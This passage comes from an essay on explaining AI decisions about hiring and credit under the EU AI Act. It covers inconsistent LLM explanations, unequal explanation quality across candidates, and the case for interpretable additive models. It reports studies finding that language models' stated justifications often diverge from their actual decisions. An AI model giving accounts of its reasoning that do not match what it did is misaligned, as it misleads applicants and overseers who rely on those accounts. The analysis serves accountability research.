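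A nurse could use such an error whatever happened inside the model, as long as the explanation makes a definite claim about her application. If the hospital tells her that she has no intensive-care experience but her CV lists four years of it, she has a clear reason to object. Using 210 CVs and four language models, Roy and colleagues also find that the models' decisions and justifications often diverge. A recruiter can look for such contradictions without knowing anything about neural networks.

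*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and different explanations when it receives the same input twice. A hospital that waits for a request before asking the model why it ranked a nurse 212th may therefore get an account unrelated to the original ranking. The hospital would do better to store the reasons when the model produces the ranking, although the Act does not expressly require this.

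A system may also give some people worse explanations than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that rejects two equally qualified candidates, advising one to gain leadership experience and reapply but telling the other only that she does not meet the requirements. A test that compares only the decisions would miss this difference, as would a recruiter who sees one explanation at a time.

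Two kinds of transparency are not much affected by these problems. An authority can test for hidden influences by changing one attribute at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, without relying on the model's explanation. A recruiter can also explain her own decision, as long as she does not simply copy what the model wrote. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests asking whether a third party's general-purpose model writes the explanations, and whether overseers know the risks of not checking them for consistency.

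### Choosing a model that people can read

Many of these problems arise because people build a model nobody can read and then try to explain it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output.

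That claim goes too far for counterfactuals, since a correctly computed one accurately states what the model would have returned. But an interpretable model avoids much of the difficulty. In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate amounts for each feature. If two missed payments lower the score by 17 points, they do so for every applicant, whatever their income or age. The loan officer can read that figure off the model, and the applicant can work out what score a different record would have given her and whether more savings ever lower it.

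This is a realistic option for credit scoring, where the inputs are mostly numbers in a table. It is much harder for the hospital's tool, which reads cover letters. Roy and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which a language model assesses each qualification separately and an automated rule then selects candidates. The rule can be simple enough to print in a letter. The model's reading of the CV remains opaque, but a nurse can check whether a result such as "no intensive-care experience" is true.

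Schnurr notes that readable models are often less accurate. A less accurate tool will refuse some people whom a better one would have approved. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models, which have a simple structure, if their components are complicated enough. The experiments on human oversight do not show that loan officers would catch more errors if the reasons on their screens were exact.

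Readable models still weaken the argument that nobody can provide output-level explanations. For tabular data, a provider can often choose a model that makes them possible. This does not mean that Article 13 bans complex models, but it is a stronger point against a deployer under Article 86. A bank that bought an opaque scoring tool when it could have licensed a readable one cannot easily argue that the main reason for refusing an applicant is impossible to explain.
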